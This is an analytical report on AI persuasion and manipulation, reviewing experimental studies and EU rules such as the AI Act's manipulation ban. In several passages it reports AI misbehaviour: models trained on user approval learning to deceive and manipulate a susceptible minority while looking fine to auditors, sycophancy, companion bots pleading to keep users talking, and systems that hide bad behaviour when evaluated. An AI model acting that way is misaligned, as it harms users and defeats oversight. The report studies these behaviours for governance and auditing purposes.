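# Regulating and Auditing AI Influence on Human Beliefs and Behaviour

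## What AI influence is, and what it would mean to audit it

AI influence is any change in what a person believes, does or feels that would not have happened without an AI system. Most concern is about chatbots, because people ask them for advice on money, health and politics, and a chatbot can adapt each message to what the person has just written.

Suppose a customer wants to borrow €10,000 for a car at 9% interest and asks the bank's chatbot whether to repay over three years or six. Three years means about €318 a month and €1,450 in interest. Six years means about €180 a month and nearly €3,000 in interest, so the bank earns more from it. The chatbot could recommend six years in different ways. It could set out both sums and point out that the customer, who has mentioned having €250 to spare each month, cannot afford the higher payment. The customer can check every step of that reasoning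 and still refuse. The chatbot could instead leave out the sums and dwell on the old car failing while the customer drives their daughter to school, and on how a parent would feel afterwards. Nothing in that reply is false, but it works through fear and guilt. Or the chatbot could falsely claim that the six-year loan is cheaper overall. The customer may well sign the same contract in all three cases.

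### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

These are cases of rational persuasion, manipulation and deception. The most useful definitions here come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a DeepMind team, restates them for a series of experiments on people.

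Influence is the broadest term. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines it by comparison with what the person would otherwise have done, believed or felt. Nobody can observe that directly, so showing that the chatbot influenced the borrower requires a baseline, such as similar customers who read a printed leaflet instead.

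Persuasion is influence that is aimed at a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could in principle resist. It includes strengthening a belief the person already holds. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions for manipulation: the output is likely to convince; it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief.

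Coercion closes off options by force or threat. The chatbot would be coercing the customer if it warned that the bank would freeze their account unless they signed. Nudging leaves the options open but changes how they are presented, as when the application form arrives with "six years" already ticked. The line between nudging and persuasion is not sharp, since El-Sayed and colleagues list default settings and decoy options among the mechanisms through which an AI system can persuade.

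Rational persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Similarly, a loan chatbot could present accurate figures and then bring up the daughter. Akbulut and colleagues therefore test a model's replies for eight specific cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

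Many philosophical accounts of manipulation require an intention to manipulate, but it is far from clear that a chatbot has intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four axes, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests two legal approaches, which are to infer the intention from the designers, the product or the user, or to ask only whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the issue by defining manipulative outputs by what a text is likely to do to its reader. This makes a system easier to audit, because text and effects leave evidence, whereas a model's intentions, if it has any, are much harder to establish.

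The same researchers separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative attempt, whether or not it succeeds, because the attempt fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm is the damage that results when influence changes a belief or an action against the person's interest. A customer who ignores the talk about the school run has suffered only process harm. A customer who is persuaded by accurate figures to take the six-year loan, then loses their job and defaults, has suffered outcome harm although nobody manipulated them.

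Outcome harm depends heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly for this reason and partly because they expect manipulative methods to produce bad outcomes more often. That expectation is reasonable, but auditors cannot infer outcomes just by measuring methods. In their trials, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

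### Where the influence comes from

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word. Its developer, the company that trains it, adjusts the program's internal numbers over a vast body of text until the predictions are good. The developer then trains the model further, usually by having people compare pairs of replies. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, then typically adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that users normally never see. A bank could turn a neutral adviser into a sales agent by changing one paragraph of that prompt.

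The instructions given to a chatbot can make a large difference to what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue. Unknown to most of them, a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. On a search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one. With a chatbot that displayed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias.

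In the transcripts, the chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of whether someone chose one were the caveats and flat descriptions the chatbots gave the other books. A loan chatbot could similarly promote the six-year loan without lying about it, by describing the three-year one without enthusiasm. The stakes in the experiment were low (no book cost more than ten dollars) and each person took part in only one session, so the size of the effect may not carry over to loans.

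Users can also instruct a model to persuade. Someone who asks a model for a political message and sends it word for word to a voter is using AI to persuade, and a fraudster can work the same way.

Training that rewards approval or time spent favours persuasion even when nobody asks for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and very open case, the companion app Chai. Its reward model learned from signs that users were staying. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations grew by up to 70%, and the share of users who kept returning rose by more than 30%. The team tracked conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and return visits, but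 none of these measures whether the extra time benefited users.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an auditor posing as an average user would have found nothing wrong.

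The everyday form of this problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. The common explanation is that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ranking method described above), the harder the training pushes towards high scores, the further the model moves from where it started, so a slight bias in the rankings can grow (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). The bias does seem to be slight. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human rankings. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected reply was, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where agreement was warranted. The information a deployer gives the model after training also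 matters. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Language models show some sycophancy before any training on human rankings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models taken from successive stages of training. Every model they tested that had only learned to predict text deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects came largely from later training. An auditor who inspected only the ranking data would therefore miss much of the cause of sycophancy.

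**Default leanings.** A model can also favour one side when neither the deployer nor the user has asked it to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) forced six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions, from student debt to software design. In fresh conversations, they then had a user who leaned one way or the other ask for help thinking the question through. On public policy, three models went along with the user, one pressed its own pick, and two mostly gave no verdict. Across all topics, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it clashed with the model's own pick, and 16% of the time when it matched. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. The paper attributes the pattern to training, "deliberately or not", because it differs so much between models.

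They measured models' replies rather than the effect on people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured that effect by having 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts tended to run in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and debates in small groups. Influence that a model was not told to exert can evidently be benign, at least in its direction. But the chatbot conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas the polls had, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that a similar result does not imply a similar process.

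### Rules, and someone to check them

Here, a governance framework means any set of rules that a developer or deployer must follow or has promised to follow. It may be a law, such as the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some manipulative AI where significant harm is likely. It may also be a voluntary code of practice, such as the one the European Commission published for general-purpose AI, or a company's own safety policy, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

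An audit is a way of finding out whether the rules are working, and the familiar model is the financial audit. An outside accountant with access to a company's ledgers checks its accounts against accounting standards and signs an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the ledgers themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the most capable AI systems, in which independent experts with secure access to confidential information verify a company's claims about safety and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as the bank's assurance that its system prompt does not favour longer loans. Evaluation measures something, such as how many more customers choose a six-year loan after talking to the chatbot than after reading a leaflet. A behavioural influence audit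 is a structured examination of how an AI system changes its users' beliefs, choices or feelings, carried out by someone able to report problems. It would need both verification and evaluation.

Auditing AI influence differs from auditing accounts in important ways. Accountants have standards to check against, and Brundage and colleagues insist that AI auditors need them too, but no agreed standard has emerged for influence. Financial records also exist before an audit begins, whereas there is no record of how the borrowers' beliefs changed until somebody runs a study to measure it. It is also unclear whom to audit. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine, but they confine their proposal to developers and leave out companies that merely deploy someone else's model. The loan chatbot's system prompt belongs to the bank, so their proposal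 would not cover it. Salvi and colleagues, writing about shopping assistants, suggest independent audits of both system prompts and model behaviour.

Some policy bodies think the present rules leave a gap. *Cognitive integrity*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends requiring safety evaluations of AI systems' effects on human cognition and behaviour, and of their cumulative effects on society. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) is worried about collective harm, which builds up across a society or a market from many small, individually lawful effects. According to its *Collective societal risks a blind spot in AI governance*, the EU's safety and digital rules largely miss the market power that comes from shaping behaviour in this way.

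That leaves two questions. Should laws, codes and company policies cover AI influence at all, given that much of it is ordinary advice and some of it does people good? And if they did cover it, could anyone outside an AI company find out whether the company was complying?

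## How strongly conversations with AI change beliefs and actions

The case for regulating AI influence depends partly on how strong that influence is. The clearest evidence comes from trials in which researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for something, then compare the people who talked with it to a control group. In these trials, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. It can also get people to sign petitions and donate money. Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen outside a study, where nobody pays people to keep talking.

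### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points along the scale (this is not the percentage of people who changed sides). Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

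Larger models were more persuasive, but size was not the main factor. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so OpenAI's later training probably caused the difference.

The team also trained models to persuade. Like the developers of Chai, they used a reward model to choose among several drafts, but theirs picked the reply it predicted would change the user's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for two open models, which anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. The smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, can run on a good laptop, and it became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

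What the models said also affected how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned them one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques favoured by political campaigners did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Election trials in the US, Canada and Poland found a similar pattern. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half of their persuasive effect.

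Many of the factual claims that models used to persuade people were wrong. The researchers' automated checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

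The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since instructing a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more opinion change. One plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of good ones. This kind of argument is hard to call rational persuasion because the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and few people could check that many in nine minutes.

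### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, so people whose survey answers change may not act differently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions, on subjects including nuclear war, pig farming and child poverty. The study involved 14,779 UK adults, with a control group that talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign and clicked to sign.

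In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversation raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 responses and newer models, it raised the rate by 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave about 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. The models were instructed to hide their persuasive intent, so the results do not show how people would respond to a chatbot that disclosed it.

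The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance. With so few conditions, and with all eight strategies raising signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), the experiments could have missed a modest relationship. But the result for factual argument is harder to dismiss, because it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

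Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different processes. In their exploratory analysis, opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The 19.7-point effect therefore mostly reflects sympathisers being prompted to act, and does not mean that a fifth of the participants were converted to a cause. The effect could still be harmful, since commercial pressure often works on people who are already leaning towards a decision. If a customer has already decided to borrow and is choosing between two car loans, an audit that measured only their opinions could miss a large effect on which contract they sign.

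### AI against experienced persuaders

A ten-point shift is easier to judge when compared with what a person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models with five groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy statements, again on a scale from 0 to 100, and the control group had a non-political chat with an AI.

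| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
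| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the human persuaders except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten statements they expected to argue best. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human debaters are apparently just as persuasive, word for word. The AI would still have the advantage in real text conversations, because nobody would deploy a chatbot at human typing speed. But we can't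 infer from this result how AI would compare with a canvasser on the doorstep, who can use their voice and face.

The participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Auditors therefore cannot rely on user complaints to reveal a chatbot that persuades people with bad information.

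In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is a much stronger test than a survey question because participants could have kept the money, though people give away a bonus they have just received more easily than their savings.

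### Does it help to know the person?

Many fears about AI persuasion centre on personalisation, or fitting the argument to what the persuader knows about the listener. The results of two prominent studies on this seem to conflict.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans held ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Debating an informed GPT-4 rather than an uninformed human raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) With an uninformed GPT-4, the odds were 22% higher,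 a difference that could have been due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on their 100-point scale. They tried putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training a model on personal data, and using that data to select replies, but none of these methods added more than one point.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the wrong numbers. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with access to personal data to humans without it, so it combines any benefit of the data with any benefit of being GPT-4. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase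 in the odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment had only 150 debates in each of these two conditions, too few to distinguish a useless technique from a powerful one, so its result is consistent with a small effect and should no longer count as evidence for a large one.

If personalisation really did help more in the debates, the format might explain why. Salvi's team instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When there is room for only one argument, it helps to know which one will appeal to a particular person. A chatbot that can make 25 claims has less need to know this, because one of them will probably appeal anyway. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar, because the versions of GPT-4 with and without personal data wrote in much the same style but seemed to raise different issues. Personal data may also have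 mattered less in the longer, freer conversations that Hackenburg's team studied, because people could explain their views as they went along and even a model without the data could adapt to them.

Results from smaller studies are just as mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one experiment but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers use personalisation in different ways. It can mean, for example, mentioning someone's circumstances to get their attention or choosing an argument that addresses their particular doubts.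 On present evidence, knowing a few demographic facts about someone adds little to the persuasiveness of a long conversation. These trials did not test whether the same is true of a chatbot that remembers a year of someone's worries.

### Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will matter as much as people fear. Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

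Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses that this is hard to know. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results, and we do not. I would not put much weight on the lack of visible results, since most conversations with chatbots are private.

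American campaigns have also only recently started trying the technology. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described campaigns experimenting with AI text conversations, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

The most obvious difference between a trial and ordinary life is that trial participants are paid. Payment explains why they sat through a conversation about electoral reform, but not why they then gave a campaign their email address or gave away a bonus they could have kept. The petition and donation results suggest that payment got participants' attention but was not what persuaded them. Simon's main point still holds, because someone outside a trial still has to get people's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves think engagement may be the main obstacle to persuading people to act.

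The trials give less support to the idea that existing views are hard to change. In the 77,000-person study, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, more than participants as a whole. In the comparison with human experts, 48% of those who opposed a statement supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. These were policy questions, though, which few people build their identity around. The petition trials, which measured actions, fit Simon's view better because the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

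People in ordinary life also hear rival messages, whereas nobody in the petition or donation trials argued for the other side. The AI's effect in the first petition experiment did persist when participants could move their donation to a different charity. The debates were closer to ordinary life in this respect, because participants had to argue against their opponent. They usually came away slightly more convinced of the side they had defended, except when they debated the informed GPT-4. Opposition may therefore reduce the effect considerably, although GPT-4 is an old model and had only a sentence or two to reply.

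Effects also fade. In the 77,000-person study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation trial, people who had talked with the AI gave no more from a new bonus than other participants. This is a serious limit for campaigns that want lasting support. It matters much less when the aim is a single act, such as signing a petition or a loan contract, because the signature still counts after the persuasion wears off.

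### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of whether persuasive messages reach people in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

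The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert campaign's estimated effect on the vote was too small to distinguish from zero.

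The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and added economic news to the home page. Even among people who received the message because of the chatbot's instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because the relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users of the covert chatbot were also somewhat more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that promoted a view more aggressively would risk losing customers.

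This is strong evidence that one cannot estimate chatbots' overall influence by multiplying the effect of a paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots. The comparison favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while some covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. But even among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert messages had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

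The trial is less informative about subjects that users raise themselves. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers on a subject already under discussion thus had five times the effect of the covert campaign.

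Getting people's attention is an obstacle for a company that wants to bring up politics with people who are asking about recipes. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Attention is hardly an obstacle in commercial advice, because the customers of a bank or bookshop have already made contact to ask about loans or books.

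Frontier models can clearly persuade people who engage with them, and in text they are more persuasive than skilled humans. How much they sway people in everyday use is far less certain, particularly when the stakes are high. Participants in these trials had at most a few pounds at stake, and most had a single conversation on each subject with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who has asked the same assistant about their health and finances for a year may trust it more, or may have learned where it goes wrong. To find out, researchers would have to follow such users over time and compare them with people whose assistant had no slant.

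## What laws and company frameworks cover, and what they leave unmeasured

The EU bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, and its older consumer law covers much milder manipulation as well. But very few rules anywhere require a company to measure how much its chatbot changes what people believe or do. Those rules mostly address election interference and other large-scale dangers, so the influence of ordinary advice and companionship goes largely unmeasured.

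### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Point (a) of its first paragraph covers manipulation, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain both points most fully, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

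Point (a) applies only when four conditions hold at once:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
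- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum treats this link as a fifth condition and concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

A hypothetical companion app offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner. When a user says goodnight, the character replies that it will be lonely until morning and begs them to stay. The developers trained the app to lengthen conversations, much as Chai's developers did, and it learned to plead because pleading worked. Nobody at the company wrote the line. The app meets the first condition because it is on the market, but the other three need more thought.

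**Technique.** The plea is better described as "purposefully manipulative" than as "subliminal", because the user can read it. The Commission reserves "subliminal" for influence outside conscious awareness, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so. These techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, and they can count even when the person is aware of them. The plea is arguably also deceptive, because a program that claims to be lonely is probably misinforming the user about itself.

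Under the Commission's reading, the word "purposefully" does not exempt the company just because it never planned the pleas. The ban covers systems that learn manipulation without anyone intending it, either from their training data or because manipulative replies earn high scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Williams and Carroll demonstrated with simulated users. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the company took appropriate steps against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company that rewards long conversations and sees them get longer would have trouble arguing that the resulting manipulation is incidental.

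The Commission is more lenient towards chatbots that make things up by accident. They may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. It is unclear whether the ban would cover the models in the large UK persuasion trials, whose claims tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Most of these models were not told to lie, but a developer who knew of those results would have reason to expect the errors.

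The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include one that is very important for audits, in which a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission thinks the ban may cover such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely.

The third condition is met if either the company's objective or the app's effect is to distort behaviour substantially. Pleas that keep a typical user talking for another four minutes probably have too little influence to qualify, but pleas that regularly keep people up until three in the morning before work probably have enough. The legal test concerns a decision the person "would not have otherwise taken", so, like the definition of influence, it needs a baseline. The obvious baseline here is the same app without the pleas.

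The Commission expects regulators to show only that the technique is capable of causing the distortion, not that it has already done so. They judge this by the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and any available information about the system's real-life effects. This approach comes from consumer law, and a company could dispute it in court because the Act itself refers to "causing" people to take a decision.

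Regulators should normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets. That would be a poor test for the models that Williams and Carroll trained, which manipulated only a small, susceptible minority. However, the Commission lets regulators judge a case from a particular person's perspective when the manipulation is highly personalised.

Most disputes over companion apps would probably be about whether they meet the **significant harm** condition. The Commission lists considerations including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up, and whether it can be reversed. As an example of psychological harm, it describes a hypothetical companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and potentially contributes to suicide. The ban does not apply to its second example,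 a companion app that is also designed to seem human and holds people's attention better as a result, but does not otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

The pleading app falls between these examples. A user who loses ten minutes' sleep has suffered a process harm but very little outcome harm, so the ban does not apply. A user who withdraws from friends over six months and cannot sleep without the app has a much stronger case, especially since the Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be apparent at first.

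Establishing what caused that harm would be difficult. The ban does not hold a company responsible for distress that arises from outside factors it could neither foresee nor control, and many users may have been lonely before they downloaded the app. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial of the app with and without the pleas, but Article 5 does not require anyone to run one. The Commission encourages companies to be transparent, give users control and follow industry standards, and it mentions prior testing as one way to reduce risk. A company that has never looked for dependence cannot simply claim ignorance, because the ban covers harm it could reasonably have foreseen, but the regulator will have less evidence to work with.

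### What the ban leaves out

Point (a) does not cover persuasion that respects people's judgement. The Commission allows lawful persuasion to appeal to emotion as well as reason, but expects the persuader to be open about the system's objectives, provide accurate information and leave people able to weigh it up.

By that standard, the bookshop chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored titles did not use lawful persuasion. Yet it would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because buying the wrong ten-dollar novel is not a significant harm. The loan chatbot that dwells on the customer's daughter is harder to judge, because the longer loan costs about €1,500 more in interest, which some families could afford and others could not.

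Changes of opinion are even harder to fit into the ban. The Commission's account of impaired decision-making covers the formation of opinions and beliefs, but some harm must still follow. The Commission mainly recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and possibly wider harm to society. If a chatbot used manipulative arguments to move voters ten points on electoral reform, it would be difficult to say which voter had suffered significant harm, even if the shift changed the referendum result. The Future of Privacy Forum draws a similar contrast with data protection law, which applies a "significant effect" test to some automated decisions. Automated political profiling could meet that test without causing significant harm.

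Point (b) gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these groups may be less able to make one. The Commission's examples include an AI system that simulates human emotion with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The pleading app would therefore be much more likely to break the rules if its users were 13. Over-indebtedness may also count as a vulnerability, even if it is temporary, so a bank could be at risk if its chatbot pushes long-term loans at customers who are already in debt.

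Loneliness does not count under point (b), because anyone can experience it and it is not a social or economic situation in the required sense. The Commission notes that point (a) may still apply, but its test is stricter. A lonely adult has to meet that test unless they also have a condition that point (b) covers, such as a long-term mental illness that amounts to a disability. This is awkward for regulating companion apps, since loneliness is probably the weakness they are best placed to exploit.

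### Consumer law and platform rules

Older EU law covers some of the cases that the AI Act's ban misses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a different decision about a purchase or contract. It does not require significant harm. The Commission notes in its AI Act guidelines that even accurate information can breach the directive if it is presented in a misleading way. The directive could plausibly apply to the bookshop chatbot and to a loan chatbot that exploited a parent's guilt. It may also cover the pleading app, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a relevant decision.

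However, it applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it does not cover political campaigns. A separate regulation on political advertising restricts the use of personal data to target online political adverts and requires disclosure of how the targeting works, including any use of AI. That regulation would not normally apply to a chatbot that favours one side when a user asks about a policy.

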